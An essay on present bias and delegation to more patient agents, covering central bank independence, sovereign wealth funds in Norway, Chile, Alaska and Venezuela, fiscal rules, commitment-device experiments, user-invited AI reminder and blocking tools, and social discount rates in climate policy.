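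Mueller's *Federal Reserve expected to tap brakes on rate hikes* (2026) reported that Trump's allies urged the Fed not to raise rates again just before the November midterm elections. The Fed left rates unchanged in October, perhaps because of the economic data, the pressure, or both. By early December, prices excluding food and energy were rising by 3.3% a year, the fastest pace in three years, and investors widely expected a rate increase at the meeting on 8–9 December, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says Kevin Warsh called to praise economy* (2026). If the Fed does raise rates then, the six-week delay will have done little harm, but the theory predicts that politicians will ask for this kind of delay before an election.

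The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns* describes reports that Trump repeatedly made private calls to Warsh for advice on Iran, AI and the economy. Such calls may not be improper, but they could still weaken the public's belief in the Fed's independence, and independence lowers expected inflation only if the public believes in it. The Supreme Court made a similar point when it wrote that "the appearance of independence is key" to the Fed's design.

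### How much of this is evidence about patience?

None of these studies measured how central bankers weigh the future. The legal indices combine long terms of office, protection from dismissal, a clear objective and limits on lending to the government. Any of these could lower inflation without a more patient person in charge. A limit on lending, for instance, removes one way of financing a deficit by printing money, whoever the governor is. Long terms may lengthen a governor's planning horizon without making the governor more patient.

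The evidence therefore supports a package of protections, and only indirectly supports the idea that the delegate should be patient. To test the effect of patience, researchers would have to compare governors who work under the same laws but differ in how much they value later outcomes. Even a convincing result would apply to the few years between an interest rate decision and its consequences, so it would be weak evidence about delegates who decide for people fifty years from now.

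If Posen is right that independence lasts only where influential groups want low inflation, the delegate is carrying out a plan that much of the public already supports and protecting it from the temptation to make exceptions. Such a public resembles the present-biased person who wants to exercise tomorrow. A public that is content with high inflation is more like the steadily impatient person, and few people there would defend a legally independent bank if the government decided to replace its governor. McCallum's objection that contracts only relocate the problem also applies to institutions, since a law cannot protect a delegate if nobody minds when the government breaks it.

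## Do sovereign wealth funds and fiscal rules make governments patient?

Public saving is a more direct test of a government's patience than interest rates are, because a government that saves gives up spending now so that a later one can spend more. Governments have tried to hold themselves to saving mainly through sovereign wealth funds and fiscal rules. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, often built up from oil or mineral income. A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on the deficit, debt or spending. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, report that 7 countries had fiscal rules in 1990 and 80 had them in 2009.

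A government can be present-biased even if none of its citizens are. Suppose one citizen has δ = 0.9 and another has δ = 0.5, and the government averages the weights they put on each year. Next year then gets 0.70 of the weight of this year, year two gets 0.76 of the weight of year one, and year three gets 0.81 of the weight of year two. The government discounts most steeply between now and next year, so it will want to revise its plans when next year arrives. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general version of this result, which Halac and Yared use to justify treating governments as present-biased. Elections can also make a government present-biased. A party that values public spending more while it is in office will discount everything after the next election by its chance of still being in government.

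### Why a minimum level of saving is often the best rule

Fixing saving in advance would be the best remedy if overspending were the only problem, but wars, recessions and illnesses sometimes make spending worthwhile. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how much freedom to leave a present-biased decision-maker when only that decision-maker knows how pressing current needs are.

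In their model, a person divides an income between spending now, c, and saving, k. They first learn their need, θ, which averages 1 and which nobody else can observe. When planning, they want to maximise

θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the well-being they get from spending and saving. When the time comes, they maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead. Dividing this by β shows that a tempted person with need θ chooses exactly as an untempted person with need θ/β would. With β = 0.8, someone with a need of 1 behaves as if it were 1.25, and an observer can't tell the difference. But if needs never exceed 1.5, anyone who behaves as if theirs were 1.6 is certainly overspending.

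For many distributions of needs, the best rule is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The table shows this rule for an income of 100, logarithmic U and W, and needs uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5.

| β | Minimum saving | Share of cases in which the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 100% |

With β = 0.8, anyone whose need is above 1 saves the minimum of 44.4, which is what the planner would choose for the average need in that group. People with smaller needs save more than the minimum but less than they planned. For example, someone with a need of 0.5 saves 61.5 instead of 66.7. As temptation grows, large spending becomes a less reliable sign of real need, so the minimum rises and leaves less freedom, until at β = 0.5 the best rule leaves no choice.

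The rule could also ban some amounts above the minimum, to try to correct the people who would choose them. But some of those people would then save less, and others more. The ban helps only if enough of them save more, which depends on how common different needs are. When temptation is weak, a simple minimum is best for almost any distribution of needs.

With only two possible needs, the rule can be even simpler. *Commitment Vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) uses needs of 0.8 and 1.2 in an earlier version of the model. Once β falls below about 0.67, a tempted person with the smaller need behaves as if that need were above 1.2, and the planner does best to impose a single level of saving.

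The delegate in this model is the tempted self, and the patient planner only limits its options. Handing the whole decision to a patient delegate would be better if the delegate could observe the needs. But if it has to ask the principal about them, the principal has a reason to exaggerate, and the delegate faces the same trade-off as the planner. A patient AI system managing a household's savings would have this problem whenever it relied on what the household told it.

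Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. The minimum on saving then becomes a cap on total spending. *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti, 2015) finds that caps on particular kinds of spending can also help, but only when present bias is weak. When it is strong, these caps distort spending without increasing saving much, and a minimum on total saving works better alone. A government with many detailed budget limits therefore doesn't necessarily have the worst self-control.

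### When needs last for several years

Amador and colleagues assume that a government's needs this year don't predict its needs next year. Halac and Yared assume that a government with high needs now will probably have high needs next year too. Under the best rule for that case, heavy spending this year unexpectedly leads to limits next year that are looser than they should be.

The looser limits deter governments from exaggerating their needs. A government in a real emergency will probably still need to spend heavily next year, so a loose limit does it little harm. A government that is only pretending expects ordinary needs next year and knows that its successor will overspend if the limit is loose. Because its present bias affects only the current year, it wants its successor to show restraint. It therefore has a reason to spend less now to keep next year's limit tight.

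When next year comes, everyone would be better off with a tighter limit than the rule sets. A government that can revise the rule every year will tighten it, and if people foresee this, the threat of a looser limit stops working. The best rule against time inconsistency is therefore time-inconsistent itself. If governments can revise the rule, the best they can do is a simple debt limit that depends on current debt and last year's need. Keeping to the original rule is also risky, because a long run of bad years can push debt to its maximum.

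Governments may also break fiscal rules. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that can spend what it likes and complies only to avoid a penalty of limited size. The paper finds that the penalty should be either zero or the largest available, and that under a condition on the distribution of spending needs, the best rule is a deficit limit backed by the largest penalty.

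### Norway

Norway puts the state's net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund reached a record NOK 20,609 billion in October 2025 (MojaNorwegia, *Norway Wealthier Than Ever*, 2025). At the end of 2024, it was worth about 490% of the yearly output of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas (IMF, 2025).

*The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, published by the Ministry of Finance, describes the rule that has governed withdrawals from the fund since 2001. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected real return, which the government first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. If the fund earns 3% and pays out 3%, it keeps its real value. If it paid out 5%, it would shrink by about 2% a year and lose nearly two thirds of its value in fifty years. The government can withdraw more in a recession and should spread large adjustments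 over several years.

The Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020) lets money leave the fund only by a resolution of the Storting, Norway's parliament. The Act sets no percentage limit on withdrawals, so a majority there could double them without changing the law. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money under rules that the finance ministry sets. The Act also bars the government from borrowing to pay for its budget while the fund has money in it, apart from some short-term borrowing. Without this ban, the government could deposit money in the fund while borrowing the same amount elsewhere, and so save nothing.

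Norway's governments have mostly respected the rule in recent years. Withdrawals were 3.0% of the fund in 2023 and 2.6% in 2024, according to the Norwegian government. The government's *Revised National Budget* puts them at 2.6% in 2025 and 2.7% in 2026. For 2027, the government proposed withdrawing NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7%, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

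However, the fund has grown so fast that obeying the rule has required little sacrifice. Between 2023 and 2026, withdrawals rose from 9.6% to 12.6% of the mainland economy's trend output even though they fell as a share of the fund. They pay for 26.8% of the budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The cut from 4% to 3% was also easy, because withdrawals were already close to 3%.

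A large fall in share prices would be a harder test. The 2027 figures imply a fund of about NOK 22,500 billion. The same spending would be 3% of the fund if it lost a tenth of its value, and 3.6% if it lost a quarter. The Norwegian government therefore says that withdrawals in normal years should be well below 3%. It also promised in *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021) to reverse the extra pandemic spending. It has done so as a share of the fund, helped considerably by the fund's growth.

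### Chile and Alaska

Chile's government depends heavily on copper, whose price swings widely. Since 2001, it has set its budget by a structural balance rule, which bases spending on an estimate of what revenue would be if the economy were running normally and copper were at its long-run price. Suppose revenue would normally be 20 but a copper boom raises it to 24. If the target for the structural balance is zero, the government may still spend only 20, and it saves the other 4. If revenue later falls to 16, it may still spend 20 by drawing on savings or borrowing.

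Chile has delegated the investing of its savings and an important part of its forecasting, while elected politicians still decide how much to save. Two panels of independent experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's trend growth. Without these panels, a finance minister could justify more spending by declaring a boom permanent. The central bank invests the savings as the government's agent. But each president sets the fiscal target at the start of their term, and the finance ministry decides on withdrawals.

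The arrangement worked well at first. The stabilisation fund held about $20 billion at the end of 2008, and the government withdrew more than $9 billion in 2009 to fight the recession. The arrangement has been less successful since. The fund fell from about $12 billion before the pandemic to about $2.5 billion at the end of 2021, and later governments did not rebuild it quickly. Governments also loosened the target from a surplus of 1% of GDP to persistent deficits, and in 2024 the structural deficit exceeded 3% of GDP against a target of 1.9%.

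Chile's Congress also relaxed a minimum level of saving for individuals. Workers have to pay into personal pension accounts, but in 2020 and 2021 Congress allowed three rounds of early withdrawals, which totaled roughly $50 billion. Some workers had lost their income in the pandemic and others had not. A general permission to withdraw cannot separate people who need the money from people who are merely tempted to spend it, which is the problem in Amador and colleagues' model.

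Alaska tried to protect its savings by giving voters a stake in them. A 1976 state constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund and forbids the legislature to spend the principal. A state corporation invests the money, but the legislature can spend the earnings. Since 1982, the state has used part of these earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was about $3,300 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

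The Alaska Permanent Fund's dividend gave many residents a reason to defend the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed using its earnings to pay for government. When oil income collapsed after 2014, the legislature spent most of about $16 billion in other reserves before it began regularly drawing on the fund's earnings in 2018. It then limited yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, but the limit is set by an ordinary law that the legislature can change.

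The constitutional protection of the Alaska fund's principal has held. But voters were defending their annual dividend, which is different from wanting the state to save more. An impatient voter would also support the dividend, and would want it to be larger. Alaska's other reserves had no such defenders, and the state spent them quickly.

### A fund that ran dry

Venezuela created a fund in 1998 to save oil income in good years. The central bank managed the money, but the government and legislature kept control of the rules and changed them several times over the next few years, reducing the state's required deposits and making withdrawals easier. The fund held about $7 billion in 2001 and less than $1 billion by the end of 2003.

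Venezuela had a real emergency in this period, when a strike shut down most of its oil industry for two months. A government that had withdrawn the money from its savings fund for that reason alone would have refilled the fund when oil prices soared afterwards. Instead, Venezuela's government put much of the windfall into a separate spending fund that the president controlled. When prices collapsed in 2014, the savings fund was practically empty. The fund's independent investment managers could not prevent this, because they had no say over deposits or withdrawals.

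A parliamentary majority could, in principle, also empty Norway's fund. Norwegian voters and parties have supported saving for decades, which may explain both the fund and the restraint in spending from it. Posen raised the same difficulty about independent central banks.

### Do fiscal rules lower deficits?

Governments often break fiscal rules. Researchers at the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, found that EU countries had kept to the EU's numerical limits only a little over half the time since 1998. France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit in the early 2000s and avoided penalties in 2003, when other governments declined to enforce it. According to the IMF, about 90% of countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020. The pandemic was a good reason, and the EU suspended its limits until the end of 2023.

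A rule can reduce deficits even if governments break it, because they may overspend by less than they would have without it. Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but cautious governments are also more likely to adopt rules. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and found that the apparent effect was weaker in studies that addressed this problem. Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud used the spread of rules among neighbouring countries to isolate adoptions unrelated to a country's own finances. They found no clear effect of rules on average, though well-designed rules seemed to improve budget balances.

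The most convincing evidence comes from Italian towns. Italy imposed fiscal rules on its municipalities in 1999 and relaxed them in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just above and just below that size, before and after the change. Towns with relaxed rules ran larger deficits and lowered taxes. The effect was stronger where mayors could stand for re-election and where voters were older, as one would expect if the rules were restraining a preference for the present.

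The national government could enforce the rules on these towns, but a national government has to enforce its own rules on itself, so the Italian result probably overstates what such rules achieve at the national level. It shows that a binding limit can change behaviour, but not how to make a limit binding on a parliament.

### Germany rewrites its limit

Germany has one of the strictest national fiscal rules. A 2009 amendment to its constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, and changing the limit takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. The government suspended the limit from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and the energy crisis. Most fiscal rules lack an enforcer that the government must obey, but Germany's has the constitutional court, which in November 2023 stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing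 into a climate fund.

In March 2025, Germany's parliament changed the constitution. It exempted defence and some related spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake, allowed €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years, and gave the federal states some room to borrow. The outgoing parliament held the vote after the election because parties that might have blocked the reform had won more than a third of the seats in the new parliament.

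A deficit limit treats borrowing for a railway and borrowing for a tax cut alike, although the railway mainly benefits people in the future. Germany had underinvested in its infrastructure for years, probably in part because of the limit, so a patient government might well have borrowed more. Whether the reform was patient depends on how governments use the money. Germany's Council of Economic Experts warned in November 2025 that much of the infrastructure fund was replacing spending that the ordinary budget would have covered. If so, the exemption for investment has indirectly funded other spending.

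### Who decides how much to save?

In all four funds, professionals invest the money and politicians decide how much to save. Norges Bank sets Norway's interest rates and manages its fund, but it has no vote on withdrawals from the fund. Its investment managers have a long planning horizon, so they can hold shares through a slump, as they did in 2008, when the fund lost 23%. But how patient Norway is with its savings depends on how much parliament decides to withdraw.

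Governments have some reason not to delegate the decision about how much to save. A central bank has one main instrument and a target that others can check within a few years. Deciding how much to save means dividing a country's wealth between the living and the unborn, and there is no agreed measure of whether a delegate has done it well. The delegate would also need to know how urgent current needs are, and ministers, who know this better, have reason to exaggerate. Chile's expert panels avoid most of these problems by answering only factual questions about copper prices and growth.

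Public saving is therefore not a good test of a delegate that is more patient than its principal, because governments have hardly ever appointed one. Where saving has lasted, elected politicians have had to choose it again every year. *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall* (Solsvik and Fouche, 2025) reports that disagreement over the budget nearly brought down the government in December 2025. *Budsjettavtalen* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026) reports that a year later the parties agreed to add NOK 7.4 billion, about 0.03% of the fund, to the proposed withdrawal for 2027. This leaves the total withdrawal well below 3% of the fund.

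## Do people want patient agents to bind them?

Governments have hardly ever handed decisions about saving to someone more patient than themselves. Such delegation is easier to try with individuals, and economists have run experiments to see who wants it. In most of these experiments, they offer people a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. A bank that locks a customer's savings is a very simple patient delegate, because it keeps to the customer's plan and refuses later requests for the money.

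### Three experiments in the Philippines

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals, except in emergencies, until the client reached a date or an amount they had set. Clients had little reason to want this restriction unless they had a self-control problem or wanted to keep money away from relatives. Of those offered the account, 28% opened one.

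After a year, clients in the group that received the offer had added about 411 pesos ($8) more to their savings than the control group, equivalent to 81% of what they started with. The estimate is imprecise. Bank staff had also visited another group simply to encourage saving, and the offer group's average gain over that group could be due to chance. But the offer made people about 6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings at all, so the lock itself probably helped. Ashraf and colleagues also report that half of the accounts never received a second deposit.

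Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Only 83 of the 781 smokers offered the contract signed it. On average they put about $11 at stake, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. In surprise tests a year after the offer, the pass rate among smokers offered the contract was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher than in the control group, where it was between 9% and 15%.

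That is a large effect for an offer that 11% of people accepted, especially since two thirds of them failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Even if every signer who passed did so because of the contract, they would account for less than 4 percentage points of the effect. The offer may also have encouraged people who didn't sign, as Giné and colleagues suggest, or the true effect may be near the bottom of the range.

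John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, asked whether people choose contracts strong enough to work. Another bank in Mindanao offered low-income residents an account that required regular deposits and let them choose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, almost three times as much as the offer of a locked account without required deposits. But of the 27% who signed up, more than half defaulted and paid a penalty of about a day's wage or more.

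Of the 63 customers who defaulted, 35 never made a second deposit. Bad luck doesn't explain this well, because if illness or lost work had caused most of the defaults, they would have been spread over the months. About 80% of customers had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed, which suggests that many of them underestimated how much pressure they would need.

### Why so few people sign

Strotz wondered why people do not precommit more often. Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) gives a numerical answer. Suppose someone has to do a task that takes an hour, such as joining a pension scheme. The hour is worth between $0 and $40 to them, depending on how busy they are, and they learn its value only on the day. Each day of delay costs them a fixed amount, such as a lost employer contribution. They are present-biased, with β = 0.7, and know it. They can stay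 free to choose the day or bind themselves in advance to the first day.

The table shows the task's average total cost, calculated from Laibson's model. The last column is for someone with no present bias, who waits exactly as long as the plan requires.

| Cost of each day's delay | Bound to the first day | Free to choose, β = 0.7 | Free to choose, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20.00 | $15.97 | $15.00 |
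| $10 | $20.00 | $19.65 | $18.28 |
| $20 | $20.00 | $21.93 | $20.00 |
| $40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

A deadline is useful only if a day's delay costs between about $11 and $37, and even then it never saves more than about $2. Below that range, waiting for a quiet day is worth more than the deadline, even for someone who waits too long, and above it the person acts at once without a deadline. If signing the contract takes $5 worth of time and trouble, nobody in this example would want to sign. Someone who wrongly believes that their β is 0.85 sees even less reason to sign, because they think a deadline would help only if delay costs between about $15 and $27 a day.

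An AI assistant that could see how busy its user was could pick the right day, which a fixed deadline can't do. But in the table's example, even a perfect assistant would save its user at most about $2 per task. It would be worth much more for tasks whose cost grows with delay, or for someone who faces hundreds of such decisions a year.

Laibson notes that very few firms sell pure commitment, and that behavioural economists or their students were involved in most of the exceptions. He concludes that demand for commitment is a special case. People with present bias often have good reason to keep their options open, so low demand for commitment doesn't mean that present bias is rare.

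### Who signs, and who should

A contract can also do harm if people misjudge their own bias. Take the hour of exercise again, with its immediate effort of 6 and later benefit of 8. At β = 0.5, only a penalty above 2 will make the person go. Suppose they believe their β is 0.7. They expect to value the exercise at 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so they choose a penalty of 0.5. When the time comes, they stay at home and pay the penalty, which leaves them worse off than having no contract.

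Someone who believed their β was 1 would expect to exercise anyway, so they would sign nothing. This person could gain the most from a patient delegate, because they take no precautions of their own, but they are the least likely to ask for one. Someone who knew their β was 0.5 would choose a penalty above 2 or, if they might be ill on the day, might decide it was too risky.

The results from the instalment accounts fit this pattern. People who showed present bias in a survey and also said they were strongly tempted were less likely to sign up. Those who did, according to John, chose higher penalties and were less likely to default. In the earlier study of locked accounts, women who showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely to open one. The two findings are compatible, since customers don't have to guess how large a penalty they need when they open a locked account.

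Some of the demand for commitment may not be about self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be worth more, so the only sensible reason to choose it was to motivate oneself. For a target of 12 visits, 49% chose it. But when the researchers offered $80 for going fewer than a certain number of times, between 27% and 34% chose that over the certain $80. A later version of the paper reports that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

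It is hard to see how both contracts could help the same person. Some people probably misunderstood what the offers were worth, or felt that they ought to accept. When the researchers told members that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go, fewer members wanted the contracts to exercise more. If demand were low mainly because members didn't know about this bias, the information should have raised it.

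Members behaved as if their β was 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. The contracts got people to exercise more, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who chose them were $8 to $19 worse off on average, even after counting the benefits of exercise. Many missed the target and lost the money, while others put off going and crammed in visits near the end. Paying everyone a small amount per visit would have worked better. The estimate of 0.55 is also well below the 0.7 Laibson used as a typical figure, so a delegate that relied on a β measured in one setting could be badly wrong in another.

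### Which self should the delegate obey?

These calculations measure a contract against the plan the person made in advance. One argument for doing so is that the person supports the plan both before and after the time comes to act. Someone who plans on Sunday to exercise on Tuesday still wants to on Monday, and on Wednesday will be glad if they did. They object only on Tuesday, when the effort in front of them most affects their judgement.

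But Tuesday's self has to do the exercise. A planner can easily be strict about effort that someone else will make, and may underrate that effort just as a tempted person overrates it. Strotz doubted that the ethical question has an answer, and his doubt applies here because having more selves on one side does not show that side is right.

The later self may also know more. In Laibson's example, the planner knows only that an hour will cost $20 on average, while the later self knows the actual cost that day. When delay costs $5 a day, a planner who insists on acting the first day pays $20 on average. The later self, though tempted to delay, pays about $16 if left alone, which is better even by the planner's own standards.

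A harder case is someone whose values change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that gives it away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent if he changes his mind. If he asks her in middle age to consent, present bias isn't the reason, because he would also want to keep land that he was due to inherit in twenty years. The β-δ model can't determine whether his wife should keep her promise.

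A delegate therefore needs to distinguish between temptation, new information and a change of mind. It can do part of this by asking the person well in advance what they want, and treating the latest such answer, rather than the first, as the plan. Someone who says they no longer want to exercise next month has revised the plan, but wanting to skip today's session doesn't change it. The delegate still needs to make an exception for news that arrives on the day, such as a fever. The approach also fails when a person's judgement is distorted for weeks at a time, as it can be in a manic episode.

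### Teaching an algorithm what you want

Many people already let an algorithm choose what they watch or listen to next. These algorithms often learn from what users do, which can mean learning from the tempted self. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what it takes for a user to correct this. In the model, a deliberate self decides whether to open each item, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold the user longest.

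Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to the user on reflection and a useful one is worth 10, but the tempting one holds the user's attention for twice as long. If enough other users really prefer the tempting kind, the algorithm recommends it by default. To get useful videos, the user has to refuse the tempting one, giving up 8 now to get 10 instead of 8 at every later step. This is worthwhile only if 10δ > 8, so the user's discount factor δ must be above 0.8. A less patient user accepts the tempting video every time, so the recommendations never change.

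Shirali expresses this as a minimum "effective horizon" of 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 steps in this example. Despite its name, it measures the user's patience, not how far ahead they plan. A button for showing disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. If that effort lowers the user's payoff by 1, the minimum falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because the user can signal their preference and still watch some of the tempting videos.

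In this model, impatient users are the least able to make the algorithm serve their considered interests, though they need its help most. An assistant that asks users about their plans could avoid this problem, since stating a plan doesn't require giving anything up. However, Shirali assumes that the deliberate self is right and that users know what each item is worth to them. The result is mathematical, and nobody has yet tested it in this form on real users.

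### Assistants that remind, delay or refuse

Reminding someone of a plan is the gentlest way to hold them to it. Reminders help people who have forgotten the plan or drifted from it, but they don't change the incentives of someone who remembers it and is tempted anyway. In the study of smokers, another group received cards with pictures of the harm smoking does. More than 99% accepted the cards, but Giné and colleagues found no significant effect on quitting, and a year later only about 6% said they were using them.

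AI systems can time their reminders better. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that asks users what they intend to do on their computer, checks the screen every two seconds and, when they stray, shows a message they can dismiss. In a three-week trial with 22 people, users were off task about 10% of the time, compared with 17% when they had a simple reminder of their intention. But language models both made these estimates and decided when to interrupt, so part of the improvement may come from users learning to do what such a model classifies as work.

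An assistant can also make people feel accountable to it. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 working adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no help. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their own progress on a seven-point scale. Average ratings were 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. People who used the coach reported significantly more progress than those who had no help, but not significantly more than those who used the questionnaire, even though they felt more accountable to the coach. That feeling might fade if users find that nothing happens when they fail.

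Who writes the plan also matters. In an experiment with 470 people, *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that a language model wrote better-formed personal goals than people did, but that people felt less committed to the model's goals and acted on them less over the next two weeks. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) similarly found that a chatbot improved people's plans, but that the control group was more committed to theirs. An assistant that improves on its user's plan may therefore have to push the user harder to follow the new one.

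A delay can work even when the user remembers the plan, for the same reason as a waiting period before an override. Suppose opening a social media app brings 5 units of pleasure and 8 of later regret. With β = 0.5, opening it is worth 1 if the pleasure is immediate, but −1.5 if the user has to wait long enough that the pleasure is also in the future.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with one sec, an app that makes users wait a few seconds before another app opens and offers to cancel opening it. Over six weeks, the 280 participants opened the delayed apps 57% less often. The wait seems too short for people to treat the pleasure of using the app as a future benefit, so it may work mainly by interrupting a habit. The offer to cancel may also explain some of the effect. One sec uses a fixed rule, but an AI assistant could apply the same idea selectively, such as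 by delaying a purchase only if it conflicts with the user's budget.

Refusal is a stronger constraint still. *Before You Scroll Again* summarises a review of digital self-control tools, which found that lockouts work better than notifications but often frustrate users. One person Choi and colleagues interviewed had to switch off a blocking program to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time than before. An assistant that understood the context would wrongly block people less often, but the one Choi and colleagues built still misjudged whether people were on task in about one in eight test cases. If an assistant only sends reminders, the user can dismiss a mistaken one with a click, but a mistaken refusal could stop them from working.

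People may also dislike giving up control even when it helps them stick to a plan. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people chose artificial agents to play a group game for them and couldn't change course during the game. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment, but most participants in one experiment said afterwards that they would rather have played the game themselves. Unequal winnings may have been part of the reason.

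Still, some people ask for outright refusal when a lapse can do serious harm. In Britain, hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to GAMSTOP, a free scheme that bars them from online gambling for at least six months. They can't leave early, and licensed gambling companies have to take part, so a person who is tempted can't move to another licensed site. An AI assistant that refused to place a bet would be much easier to get around, unless the gambling sites refused as well.

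## What discount rate should a patient delegate use?

A delegate that serves one person can take its discount rate from that person's plan. But a delegate that decides how much a country should spend to prevent damage a hundred years from now has no such plan, because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and the living disagree. Economists have argued about which rate to use mostly in the case of climate change, where the costs of acting come early and most of the benefits come late. Their dispute shows why "be more patient" is too vague for a delegate to carry out.

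### Two reasons to discount

The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the value of future costs and benefits. Many economists derive it from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is the pure rate of time preference, which discounts later welfare only because it is later. A ρ of 1.5% a year corresponds to an annual discount factor δ of about 0.985. At that rate, a person's well-being counts for about 23% as much if they live a century later. A lower ρ means more patience in the sense used so far.

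The second term combines g, the yearly growth in consumption per person, with η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2, a quarter as much. The same is true of a richer neighbour today, so this term has nothing to do with patience. If people were going to be poorer in the future, g would be negative and the term would make an extra dollar worth more to them than to us.

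### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a British government review that called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The economist William Nordhaus recommended a much more gradual start. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rates they used.

| | ρ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
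| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

On Stern's figures, people will be about 3.6 times as rich in a century, so an extra dollar will be worth about 27% as much to them as it is to us. His ρ takes off roughly another tenth, leaving 25%. On Nordhaus's figures, people will be about seven times as rich, and because η is 2, an extra dollar will be worth about a fiftieth as much. His ρ then cuts that by more than three quarters. Nordhaus's discount rate falls over time as growth slows, and *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts it at 4.5% in the long term. At that rate, the damage would be worth about $12,300 today, still only a twentieth of Stern's figure.

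Patience, measured by ρ, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, or about a third. If Nordhaus had used Stern's ρ but kept his own η and g, his rate would have been 4.1% and he would have valued the damage at about $18,000. A delegate could therefore be as patient as Stern and still recommend a policy much closer to Nordhaus's.

The value of η is also an ethical choice. Someone who cares a lot about inequality will choose a high η, which reduces what they would spend on the future if people then are richer. A high η has the opposite effect if the damage falls mainly on people poorer than those who would pay to prevent it, as may happen with climate change. A single figure for average growth does not reflect this difference in income.

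### Should later lives count for less?

Ramsey thought it was "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones. Other economists, including Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod, agreed that every generation's well-being should count equally. The argument is that people do not choose when they are born, and a broken leg hurts as much in 2126 as in 2026. With ρ at 1.5%, one death today would count as much as about twenty deaths two hundred years from now, which is hard to defend to the people who will be alive then.

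Stern accepted this argument. He set ρ at 0.1% instead of zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will die out, leaving nobody to benefit. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that in a family line of constant size, whose members care equally about every generation, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of human extinction. Individual deaths don't affect the rate, because a descendant takes each person's place.

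They also point out that preventing extinction this year is worth less when the yearly risk of extinction is higher. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, but if it is 1%, only about 100. A delegate that raised its estimate of the risk would therefore be willing to spend less on reducing it. This holds only if the danger is permanent. If the danger will soon pass, surviving it is worth much more.

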